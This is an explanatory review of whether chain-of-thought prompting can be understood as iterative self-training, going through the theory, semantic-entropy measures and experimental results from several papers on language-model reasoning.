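# Chain-of-Thought Prompting as Iterative Self-Training: What the Comparison Claims and What the Evidence Shows

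## What are chain-of-thought prompting and self-training?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before its final answer. Self-training teaches a model from labels or solutions that the model, or an earlier version of it, produced. CoT prompting dates from 2022, while self-training began in the 1960s with machines that picked patterns out of noise. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two share a structure, because both feed a model's own output back to it.

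### Language models, inputs and weights

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a model that estimates a probability distribution over text. In practice, the model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. If the program always picks the most probable token ("greedy decoding"), the same question yields the same answer every time. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities ("sampling"), the answers vary from run to run, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A model can therefore give many possible answers to a question, some far more probable than others, and a single reply shows only one of them.

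There are two ways to change the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs. A user can change the input, usually called the prompt. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers that turn input into probabilities, unchanged, and the effect lasts only as long as the prompt is present. A developer can instead change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model on further examples. This makes outputs like those in the examples more probable for every later prompt.

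Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also changes the model's weights. The model samples outputs, a program checks each final answer, and training raises the probability of the outputs that pass. The check, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with a known solution, is independent of the model.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

A common way to prompt a model is to put a few solved examples before the real question ("few-shot" prompting). Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this format but added reasoning steps between the question and the answer in each example.

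They illustrate this by asking how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the solved example in the prompt gave only the answer, the model wrongly answered 27. When the same example included its steps (Roger has 5 tennis balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. These written steps are called a reasoning trace.

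The best-known result concerns PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. With eight worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best, 55%, came from a fine-tuned GPT-3 combined with a second model trained to check its solutions. Small models did not improve or got worse. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and Wei and colleagues describe the traces of such models as fluent but illogical. The benefit appeared only once models reached around 100 billion weights.

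Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the trace improved accuracy. On LaMDA, another Google model, CoT prompting raised GSM8K accuracy from 6.5% to 14.3%. When they had the model print a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no words, accuracy was 6.4%. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. For these models, the gain therefore depended on having meaningful text before the answer.

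Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's traces that had ended in a correct answer and found all but one or two of them sound. In one exception, a third of 36 penguins went swimming and another third went to eat. The model calculated that each group had 12 members and correctly gave 12 as the number remaining, but it never subtracted the two groups from the total. Models rarely reach a correct answer by chance in this way when the answer can be any number, but Wei and colleagues warn that this is much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

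Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples. Their "zero-shot" version adds one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and runs the model twice. In the apples example, the first prompt would be the question plus that sentence, and the model would reply with a trace. The second prompt would be the first prompt and the trace, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Kojima and colleagues call this second prompt "self-augmented" because it contains text that the same model just generated.

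On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the added sentence raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%. The wording mattered a good deal. "Let's think" reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, about the same as with no added sentence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with the method. Kojima and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes reached the right number, kept reasoning, and ended with a wrong one.

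All of these figures are now out of date. In a pilot study in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (He, Liu and Sanchez, 2026), every method compared, including plain zero-shot CoT, scored 100% on MultiArith. The 2022 experiments still show fairly cleanly what a trace does for a model that, as far as Kojima and colleagues could tell, nobody had specially engineered for multi-step reasoning.

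### Majority voting

Both of those studies used greedy decoding, so each question got a single trace. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many traces for the same question, discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. They call this self-consistency, and it needs no labels or training. A plainer name is "majority vote", though the winning answer only needs more votes than any other answer. If the sampled answers are a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave that answer and 0 otherwise.

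Voting over sampled answers rests on the hypothesis that errors in reasoning are varied and tend to lead to different answers, while sound lines of reasoning converge on the same one. With 40 samples per question, the vote raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. But if a model's most probable answer to a question is wrong, more samples only make that answer more likely to win. For example, when LaMDA had to join the last letters of four words, it got 8.2% right both with a single trace and with the vote.

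Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole output, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1% against 74.4% for unweighted votes), because the model rated its outputs as about equally likely. The useful signal was how often an answer came up across samples. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions.

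### Self-training

Self-training grew out of a shortage of labelled data. Labelling takes human effort and raw data are easy to collect, so a developer often has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Learning from both is called semi-supervised learning.

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed an early case of self-training. He first proved that a machine learning to detect an unknown, recurring pattern with a teacher's help converges to the best possible detector. He then removed the teacher and had the machine learn from "its own output instead". This version does not converge to the best detector, but Scudder found that it performs almost as well in any practical case.

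*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), describes the modern procedure, which is a loop. For example, a dataset of handwritten digits might have 600 labelled images and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones (the probabilities below are invented for illustration).

1. Train a classifier on the 600 labelled images and run it on the rest. It gives one image a probability of 0.98 of being a 7. It gives another 0.45 for a 4 and 0.40 for a 9.
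2. Keep the confident cases. With a threshold of 0.95, the first image receives the label 7 and joins the training set. The second stays in the unlabelled pool.
3. Retrain on the 600 images plus the newcomers, then go back to the pool. The new classifier may be surer about the second image. The loop ends when the pool is empty or when no remaining image clears the threshold.

The label 7 in this example is a pseudo-label, which is the model's own prediction used as if it were the correct label. The loop depends on selecting only some examples in each round. Amini and colleagues explain that if the classifier labelled the whole pool in the first round, retraining would produce a classifier that performs just like the one before it.

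The threshold is hard to set. A low threshold lets in wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on confidence scores that may be biased by a small labelled set. The next classifier learns from the wrong labels and mislabels more images, an effect that the survey compares to a snowball.

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied a very simple version of self-training to deep neural networks. The network labelled every unlabelled image with the class it rated most probable, without a confidence threshold, and recomputed these labels at each update of the weights. To limit the harm from early mistakes, the pseudo-labels had no influence at the start of training and gained it gradually. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with 600 labelled images, the error rate on test images fell from 8.57% to 5.03%.

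It may seem odd that this works at all, since nobody tells the classifier anything new about which digit is which. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, had already given a careful answer. Unlabelled examples carry no information about labels unless one assumes some link between the two. The assumption they chose is that classes are well separated, so that a good classifier should seldom be in doubt. They built it into training by maximising

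(fit to the labelled data) − λ × (entropy of the predictions on unlabelled data),

where entropy measures doubt and λ sets how heavily doubt counts against the classifier. Self-training, they note, amounts to the case λ = 1. Lee makes the same connection and measured it: training on pseudo-labels cut the average entropy on unlabelled digits from 0.0349 to 0.0067.

How much this helps depends on whether the assumption holds. In Grandvalet and Bengio's tests on artificial data with two separate clusters, one per class, a classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples had an average error rate of 14.9%, and their method had one of 14.1%. Knowing every label would have lowered the rate to 10.4%, so using the unlabelled data gave less than a fifth of the improvement that labelling it would have given. When they moved the boundary between the classes so that it cut through the middle of each cluster,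 their tuning procedure set λ close to zero, and the method did about as well as training on the labelled data alone. Another method that still relied on the clusters got steadily worse as more unlabelled data was added.

### Entropy and semantic entropy

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

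measured in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

This is easy to apply to a digit classifier with ten possible outputs. Free text is harder because "9", "nine" and "there are 9 apples left" are different strings with one meaning, so counting strings would indicate uncertainty where there is none. *Semantic entropy* measures the spread over meanings instead. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) calculates it by sampling several outputs, grouping those that mean the same (each must entail the other), adding up the model's probabilities within each group, and computing the entropy over the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed such measures in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch confabulations, their word for output that is both arbitrary and incorrect.

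Wu and colleagues use a simpler estimate that needs only counting. Sample N answers, sort them into groups C₁ to Cₖ by meaning, and let gⱼ = |Cⱼ| / N be the share of answers in group j. The estimate is then −Σ gⱼ log gⱼ. For arithmetic, sorting by meaning comes down to comparing the final numbers. Suppose a model answers the apples question three times:

| Three sampled answers | Shares | Semantic entropy (bits) | Divided by the maximum |
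|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 9, 27 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.918 | 0.579 |
| 9, 27, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 | 1 |

The middle row comes from −(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) = 0.390 + 0.528, and the bottom row is log₂ 3. He et al. use the scaled version in the last column, which runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of samples. With three samples, the estimate is coarse because it can take only these three values. A model that answers 9 four times in five will still give three 9s about half the time, and score zero.

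The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. Three answers of 27 also have a semantic entropy of zero.

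## What does the comparison claim?

In a paper presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu and colleagues observe that CoT prompting and self-training both use a model's own output to make its predictions less uncertain, and they design a new prompting method modeled on self-training. Their argument relies on a table that matches the parts of the two procedures, a theorem about a very simple classifier, and an assumption that extends the theorem to language models.

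### Prompting in rounds

Self-training is a loop, and ordinary CoT prompting is not. The model writes one trace, gives one answer and stops. Wu and colleagues therefore compare self-training with *iterative CoT*, in which each round's input includes the traces and answers of earlier rounds. If q is the question, r a trace and a an answer, round t looks like this:

(q, r₁, a₁, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) → (rₜ, aₜ).

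Suppose a model's first trace on the apples question leaves out the 6 apples the cafeteria bought and ends with the answer 3. The second prompt contains the question, that trace and the answer 3. The model may add the missing apples and answer 9, or it may repeat the mistake. Its weights are the same in both rounds. Computing the semantic entropy of several sampled outputs shows how uncertain the model is in a given round.

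Under this definition, a single trace is only the first round, which corresponds to a classifier before any self-training. Most of the classic results on CoT prompting come from single traces, so the comparison does not explain them.

### How the parts correspond

| Self-training | Iterative CoT |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Answer given the trace |
| Initial classifier | First trace |
| Optimal classifier | Set of reliable traces |
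| Weight update | Revision of the trace |

A classifier turns an input into probabilities over labels. A language model with a reasoning trace in its prompt turns a question into probabilities over answers. Changing the trace changes those probabilities, so in this sense the trace corresponds to the classifier's weights. But a trace about apples is of little use for a question about trains, whereas a classifier applies to every input.

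The initial classifier usually comes from a small set of labelled examples, while the first trace comes from a language model already trained on a lot of text, much of it containing worked solutions. Both starting points are better than chance, and each loop depends on how good its starting point is.

Wu and colleagues match the single best classifier in their theorem with the many different traces that can lead soundly to the answer 9. One can measure how far a classifier is from the best one as an angle, but there is no obvious angle between a faulty trace and a set of good ones.

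The comparison is loosest where it matches weight updates to revisions. A weight update follows a formula that lowers a stated loss, while a revision is another run of the language model on a longer prompt and is not guaranteed to lower any loss.

### Four separate claims

The comparison bundles together several claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest:

1. Both methods feed a model's output back to it.
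2. Uncertainty falls on average over the rounds, though not for every item.
3. Both loops can reinforce errors. A classifier may train on its own wrong labels, and a language model may turn a correct answer into a wrong one in a later round, which Wu and colleagues call *over-reasoning*.
4. Lessons from one method improve the other.

If prompting runs in rounds, the claim that output is fed back in is true by definition. The theorem is relevant to the claim about uncertainty, and only experiments can show whether lessons from self-training carry over to prompting. Wu and colleagues' method improves the first prompt, as a developer would improve the initial classifier in self-training, and then decides for each question whether to run more rounds. The method could test well even if the theory behind it were wrong, since many useful methods have come from loose analogies.

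### A classifier that turns towards the optimum

The theorem builds on a result from *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021). In that paper, the data form two clusters, one per class, centred at μ and −μ. Each point is its cluster's centre plus random noise, which is equally likely in every direction and less likely further out. Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters are the standard example. The classifier is a vector β of length 1. It gives a point x the score s = β · x and predicts the positive class if s is above zero and the negative class if s is below zero. The best possible classifier points in the direction of μ.

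In each update, the current classifier labels a fresh batch of unlabelled points, a gradient step moves β to fit those pseudo-labels better, and the algorithm rescales β to length 1. Frei and colleagues explain that without rescaling, training could lower the loss just by making β longer, because their loss depends only on the size of the scores. Doubling the length of β would turn a probability of 0.73 into 0.88 without changing any labels.

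They prove that, with high probability, this procedure gets as close as one likes to the best possible error rate, provided it has enough unlabelled points and a low enough initial error rate. Getting within ε of the best error rate on d-dimensional data takes roughly d/ε² unlabelled points. With Gaussian clusters and the usual logistic loss, the highest initial error rate the theorem allows is less than 0.1%. Self-training may well work from higher initial error rates, but the theorem does not cover them.

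Wu and colleagues also describe how each point's uncertainty changes as β turns towards μ. In a two-dimensional example, the optimum is at 0°, the initial classifier is at 30°, and the points are at distance 2 from the origin. A point's score is s = 2 × cos(angle between the point and the classifier), and the probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

A point at −30° starts 60° away from the classifier. Its score is 2 × cos 60° = 1, which gives p = 0.73. When the classifier reaches 0°, the angle is 30°, the score is 1.73 and p = 0.85. The entropy falls from 0.84 to 0.61 bits.

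A point at −70° is initially 100° from the classifier, on the negative side of the boundary, with a score of −0.35 and p = 0.41. When the classifier reaches 20°, it is at a right angle to the point, so the score is 0 and p = 0.5. At the end, the score is 0.68 and p = 0.66. The entropy rises from 0.98 bits to 1, the maximum for two classes, and then falls to 0.92.

Every point follows one of four patterns, depending on its direction:

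| Direction of the point | Entropy | Predicted label | Example (probability of the positive class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60° to 0° | falls | stays | −30°: 0.73 → 0.85 |
| 0° to 30° | falls, then rises | stays | 15°: 0.87 → 0.88 → 0.87 |
| 30° to 90° | rises | stays | 60°: 0.85 → 0.73 |
| −90° to −60° | rises, then falls | flips | −70°: 0.41 → 0.50 → 0.66 |

Points on the opposite side of the origin behave the same way, with the classes swapped. The main text of Wu and colleagues' paper gives the same region for two of the patterns, but the proof in its appendix gives them different regions.

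These patterns describe single points, and they are not enough to show that entropy falls on average. The range of directions in which entropy only rises is as wide as the range in which it only falls, so if the data were spread evenly in all directions, turning the classifier would leave the average unchanged. Wu and colleagues show by simulation that the average falls.

The fall in average entropy also follows from Frei and colleagues' assumptions. If the classifier is at an angle θ to the optimum, the scores of the two classes centre on ±|μ| cos θ, with the same symmetric noise around each centre. As θ shrinks, the centres move apart, so fewer points have scores near zero and the average entropy falls. The fall therefore results from the data's cluster structure, which fits Grandvalet and Bengio's older argument that unlabelled data help only if one assumes some link between the data and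 the labels.

### Corrections pass through doubt

Wu and colleagues attribute corrected predictions to falling entropy, but their theorem does not really support this. A label flips only if the predicted probability p moves from one side of 0.5 to the other. If the classifier turns smoothly, p must pass through 0.5, where entropy is highest, so every point whose label changes becomes more uncertain before it flips. Points whose entropy only falls keep their original label, whether it is right or wrong.

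The reading also fails for some points when we compare their start and finish. The point at −70° ends slightly less uncertain than it began. But a point at −85° goes from 0.30 to 0.54, so its label flips to the one the best classifier would give, while its entropy rises from 0.88 to 0.99 bits. In this example, a point that flips ends up more uncertain than it started if it lies between −90° and −75°.

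Some flips are also mistakes, because noise can put a negative-class point in the region around −70°, where the turning classifier changes its correct label to a wrong one. Most points in that region belong to the positive class, so the flips correct more labels than they make wrong. The mistaken flips are perhaps the closest analogue to over-reasoning in the theorem.

With large updates, a classifier's probability can jump past 0.5 without landing on it. A language model can jump further, because a new trace in the prompt may change its probabilities abruptly. It could answer 27 three times in one round and 9 three times in the next. Semantic entropy would be zero in both rounds, so it would not change when the answer was corrected. A rule that stops the rounds once entropy is low would have stopped at 27, before the correction.

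### The step to language models

To connect the theorem to language models, which it does not mention, Wu and colleagues assume that an answer with lower semantic entropy is more likely to be correct. The rest of the argument depends on this assumption, which they do not prove.

Decent evidence supports a version of the assumption that compares different questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.79, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

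They also say the measure does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, traced some such errors to missing definitions. (This is a different Wu.) Contracts and technical manuals often give a familiar word a special meaning and define it in one place. They asked three language models multiple-choice questions that depended on such definitions, with and without the definition in the prompt. Without it, the models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither this agreement nor the models' stated confidence reliably revealed the error. Supplying the source's definition fixed most of the errors on synthetic questions and about half of those on real contracts. A definition drawn from the model's prior knowledge did not fix the errors, which is a problem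 for any loop that relies only on the model's own output.

Iterative CoT also requires that lowering the entropy on a question makes the answer to that question more likely to be correct. This does not follow from a comparison between questions, which can show only that questions with lower entropy are answered correctly more often on average.

Switching to greedy decoding reduces the semantic entropy of repeated answers to zero on every question without improving the model's most probable output. This is the language-model equivalent of making β longer, which Frei and colleagues had to rule out explicitly. The assumption about semantic entropy has no comparable safeguard.

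### One question and many

The largest difference between the two methods is that a classifier in self-training learns from a whole population of unlabelled points, while iterative CoT works on one question at a time.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the classifier trains only on the point at −70°. It starts at 30° and gives the point a 0.41 probability of being positive, so the pseudo-label is negative. Each update turns the classifier further away from the point, until it reaches 110°, directly opposite. The pseudo-label stays negative throughout, while the probability of the positive class falls to 0.12 and the entropy falls from 0.98 to 0.53 bits.

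In the full theorem, the same point gets the positive label because all the other points turn the classifier towards 0°. The point's own pseudo-label pushes the classifier the wrong way until it has passed 20°, and helps only after that. A single question can't be corrected this way because there are no other points to turn the classifier.

A language model can still correct itself on a single question, since its fixed weights contain far more information than one arrow. It may be able to solve the problem but have made an error in the first trace. In that case, the correction is explained by what the model had already learned, which has no counterpart in the theorem.

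He et al. accept Wu et al.'s comparison and extend it from one question to many without changing any weights. Their method samples several traces for each unlabelled question, keeps a trace only if the answers have low semantic entropy, and uses the stored traces as worked examples for new questions.

In their pilot study, the answers that passed this filter were correct 91% of the time on GSM8K, 96% on SVAMP (another set of arithmetic word problems) and 97% on AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). This is good evidence for comparing entropy between questions. On new questions, accuracy rose by only two points over zero-shot CoT on SVAMP and one on GSM8K, and the borrowed traces lowered it somewhat on AQuA despite the accurate labels.

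He et al. explain that a reasoning trace can be correct for its own question but irrelevant to the next. Someone has to choose suitable examples for a prompt because it only places a few side by side, whereas a classifier's weights combine what many examples have in common.

### Context and weights

Recent theory weakens the objection that prompting is different in kind from self-training because it doesn't change a model's weights. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies the two-cluster problem with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The prompt contained all the data, some points with labels and most without, and the network classified a new point while its weights stayed fixed.

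A simplified network with one layer made no use of the unlabelled points. With about ten labelled examples, adding up to roughly 10,000 unlabelled ones had no effect. Networks with more layers did benefit, and Li and colleagues show that they can compute estimates of the form

μ̂ = Σ aᵢ (XᵀX)ⁱ Xᵀy,

where X holds the points, y holds the labels (with 0 for a missing one) and the aᵢ are numbers that depend on the network. The formula amounts to pseudo-labelling. Xᵀy is a first estimate of the direction of μ from the labelled points alone. Multiplying by X scores every point against that estimate, which gives pseudo-labels, and multiplying by Xᵀ re-estimates the direction from them. Each higher power of XᵀX is another round.

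There, the rounds happen inside the network, with no written steps. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (Liu and Yang, 2026) moves them into the output and is the closest formal link between the two methods. Its transformer outputs an estimate of each cluster's centre, receives that estimate as part of its input, and outputs a better one. The first step uses the labelled points. Each later step follows the expectation-maximization procedure, calculating how likely each unlabelled point is to belong to each cluster and then moving the centres accordingly.

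Liu and Yang prove that a four-layer transformer can carry out these steps and that training can find suitable weights, given a proper starting point. Any method that uses only the N labelled points has an excess error of at least order 1/√N. Their method reduces this to order 1/√(N + poly(M)), where M is the number of unlabelled points and poly(M) grows with M.

So a chain of steps in a prompt can be self-training, but the steps in this proof are lists of numbers that the network is trained specifically to produce. The gain also comes from having many unlabelled points in the prompt. Liu and Yang note that with only one, their set-up reduces to ordinary few-shot prompting. Their result therefore answers the objection about weights but not the one about population.

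Mistakes also persist differently in weights and in context. A wrong pseudo-label shifts the weights slightly, which affects the model's outputs for all later inputs. A wrong trace has no effect on other conversations, but it stays in the prompt in full, and the model processes it again in every round.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured the effect by putting failed solutions in the prompts of 11 models. They told the models to check each failed solution before writing a new one. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. On hard problems from the AIME 2024 contest, one failed solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 52% to 18%, but lowered GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%.

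Labelling the draft as incorrect did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues directly compared the structure of solutions and found that new attempts resembled the failed draft more than attempts from a clean start did. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect in long tasks, where models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

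These experiments support the claim that both loops can reinforce errors, but the mechanism and the remedy differ. A developer who finds bad pseudo-labels has to retrain the classifier, while a user can delete a bad trace and start again.

### One long trace and several rounds

Models can also revise their work within a single trace, for example by writing "wait, that is wrong" and continuing. This seems to revise the trace without starting a new round, and it is unclear whether the comparison covers it.

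*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes revising an error while reasoning from reviewing a finished answer in a later turn, which earlier work had found unreliable without outside feedback. Its experiment plants an error in one step of a correct trace, removes everything after that step and has the model continue. The model explicitly repaired the error in 27% of cases. In 45% it reached the right answer without addressing the error, and in 28% the error carried through to a wrong answer.

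Models vary a lot in how well they repair a trace. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also planted errors in traces, testing models with 7 to 671 billion weights. Every model corrected some of the errors, but success rates still fell by an average of 78% for models under 30 billion weights and 42% for larger ones. These averages exclude DeepSeek's R1, which was trained to write long traces and recovered much better.

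One could stretch the definition of iterative CoT to count each step of a long trace as a round, but most steps do not end in an answer. To measure semantic entropy partway through, an experimenter therefore has to stop the model there, sample many continuations and compare the answers they reach.

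## Does repeated prompting reduce uncertainty and improve answers?

Wu and colleagues built a prompting method from their comparison and tested it on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Across ten datasets, the method beat a majority vote over three reasoning traces by about four points on average. Other groups have since tested repeated revision on much newer models, with mixed results. A second round can help a lot when the first answer is likely to be wrong, but it often makes the answer worse when the first is likely to be right. Some of the largest gains probably come from extra samples, longer reasoning or outside feedback.

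### How the method works

Wu and colleagues' method needs no labelled answers, either to search for a good prompt (steps 1 and 2) or to run the extra rounds (steps 3 to 6).

1. Write candidate prompts. The model reads a few questions from the dataset and extends "Let's think step by step" with a sentence that suits them. Repeating this produces several candidates.
2. Choose one. The model tries each candidate on a separate set of questions, and the prompt with the lowest average semantic entropy wins.
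3. Sample three traces for the question at hand, and get an answer from each.
4. Stop if the semantic entropy of the answers is 0.95 or less, and return the majority answer.
5. Otherwise, ask for a different approach. The new prompt contains the question, an earlier trace and its answer, and tells the model to re-evaluate "from alternative perspectives". A program then measures how much the new traces overlap with the old ones, using the Jaccard index (shared content divided by total content). Two traces that share 20 of their 50 distinct words would score 0.4. If the overlap is too large, the model tries again.
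6. Get new answers from the new traces alone, without the old ones in the prompt, and return to step 4. If the rounds run out first, the most frequent answer across all rounds wins.

The threshold of 0.95 bits is just above the entropy of a two-to-one split (0.918 bits), so a second round starts only when all three answers differ. If a majority agrees on a wrong answer, there are no further rounds to correct it.

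Choosing the prompt by entropy has a similar weakness, since a prompt that led to the same wrong answer every time would have zero entropy and be chosen. Wu and colleagues do not compare the chosen prompt with the rejected candidates, so the gain from this part could come from choosing by entropy or from adding a sentence about the task.

### Results with GPT-3.5

All the experiments used one model, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125. Six of the ten datasets test arithmetic, two test commonsense, and two test symbol manipulation (joining the last letters of words and tracking coin flips). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

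| Method | Average of ten | AQuA | CommonsenseQA | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning prompt | 46.8 | 38.6 | 74.5 | 1.4 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 74.5 | 55.5 | 73.6 | 55.0 |
| Vote over three traces | 79.5 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 66.2 |
| Vote with tailored prompt | 81.4 | 65.7 | 76.7 | 68.4 |
| Vote with extra rounds | 83.3 | 69.3 | 77.5 | 75.8 |
| Full method | 83.7 | 70.1 | 76.7 | 77.2 |

The extra rounds account for most of the improvement over voting, and the tailored prompt adds only 0.4 points on top of them. The gains are also uneven, with AQuA, last letters and AddSub (simple addition and subtraction problems) contributing about 60% of the total.

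The method does little on commonsense questions. It scored 66.7% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, barely above the 66.2% that GPT-3.5 scored with no reasoning prompt. Having the model re-read the question, a simpler technique, did better on both commonsense datasets when combined with a three-sample vote. Wu and colleagues suggest that these questions depend on facts the model may not have learned in training, and that further reasoning cannot supply a missing fact.

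The evidence for over-reasoning comes mainly from AQuA. When Wu and colleagues ran the same number of rounds on every question, accuracy peaked at 67.3% and fell to 62.6% by round five, a drop of about 12 of the dataset's 254 questions. The adaptive version reached 70.8% in round two and 71.3% by round five. It took 4 hours 18 minutes, compared with 6 hours 29 minutes for the fixed version.

AQuA results seem to vary a lot between runs, though. With only one round, the full method is a three-sample vote with a tailored prompt, and it scored 60.2% in this experiment but 65.7% in the main comparison. That 5.5-point difference is larger than the 4.7-point fall from 67.3% to 62.6%. If the fixed version also started near 60.2%, it was still slightly above its starting score after five rounds.

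### The bus-route example

Wu and colleagues illustrate over-reasoning with a question about bus routes. There are 3 buses from M to N, 4 from N to O, 1 from O to P and 3 from P to Q. How many ways are there to travel from M to Q? The answer is 3 × 4 × 1 × 3 = 36.

| Trace | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 186,624 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 186,624 | 186,624 |

In the first round, traces 1 and 2 multiply the numbers correctly and get 36. Trace 3 raises each number to the power of itself before multiplying, which gives 27 × 256 × 1 × 27 = 186,624. In the second round, trace 2 gives 36 again and trace 3 repeats its mistake. Trace 1 now contains no reasoning, only a line hoping the explanation was helpful, an offer of further assistance and the answer 186,624. This changes the majority answer from 36, which is correct, to 186,624.

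The semantic entropy is 0.918 bits in both rounds because the answers split two to one each time, so it doesn't show that anything went wrong. The adaptive method gets this question right because it stops after the first round, but it would also have stopped if the first round had produced the second round's answers.

In another example, a traveller goes 3 km south, 5 km east, 3 km north and 2 km west, ending 3 km from home. Wu and colleagues show the adaptive method correcting a wrong first answer by running a second round. But the printed first-round traces end in 5 km, 2 km and 5 km. Two of the three agree, so a threshold of 0.95 should have stopped the method at the wrong answer of 5 km.

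### Extra samples or better reasoning?

A three-sample vote is a weak baseline for a method that may draw three more traces in every round. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested larger votes on GSM8K with an earlier version of GPT-3.5 and reported accuracy of 82.5% with three samples, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Going from three samples to nine added 5.7 points, while Wu and colleagues' full method added 3.8 points to a three-sample vote on the same dataset. The comparison is rough, because the model versions differ and the adaptive method draws extra traces only when it finds no majority.

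Sampling again would help on exactly those questions, even if the model didn't reflect on its earlier traces. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.5 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 (these numbers are invented). If we take three samples, at least two are right 50% of the time. All three differ 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 18% of the time, and picking one at random is then right in a third of cases, which adds 6 percentage points. Voting over three samples is therefore right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a single sample.

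Suppose a program discards every three-way tie and draws three fresh samples. Accuracy rises to 50% + 18% × 56% = 60%. This four-point gain happens to match the average gain that Wu and colleagues report. They do not test this alternative, so their results cannot show whether the gain comes from better reasoning or from extra draws.

A fall in entropy under the adaptive method also doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to greater certainty. A question reaches the second round only when its three answers all differ, so its entropy starts at the maximum and can only stay the same or fall. In the invented example, fresh draws would lower it 82% of the time.

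Running every question for a fixed number of rounds avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues did this for three rounds on AQuA, and entropy moved steadily in one direction for some questions, reversed direction for others and stayed the same for the rest. Their plot linking low entropy to high accuracy uses a sample of only 100 questions and compares different questions, not successive rounds of the same one.

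### Reusing traces that agree

Semi-CoT, the July 2026 method from He and colleagues, reuses low-entropy traces as worked examples for other questions. For each question it accepts, it stores only the shortest trace that reaches the majority answer.

For the entropy filter, He and colleagues prove that if the scaled entropy of K samples is at most δ, the most frequent answer has a share of at least K^(−δ). With three samples and δ = 0.6, for example, the share is at least 3^(−0.6) ≈ 52%, so an accepted answer needs two of the three votes. This guarantees agreement among the samples, but they have to assume that low entropy is linked to correctness.

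| Dataset | Questions accepted | Accepted answers correct | Zero-shot CoT accuracy | Semi-CoT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 35 of 45 | 97% | 88% | 86% |
| SVAMP | 81 of 90 | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| GSM8K | 81 of 90 | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| MultiArith | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of correct answers is less impressive when compared with the model's ordinary accuracy. On GSM8K the model was already right 89% of the time, so the filter removed few errors. It was more useful on AQuA.

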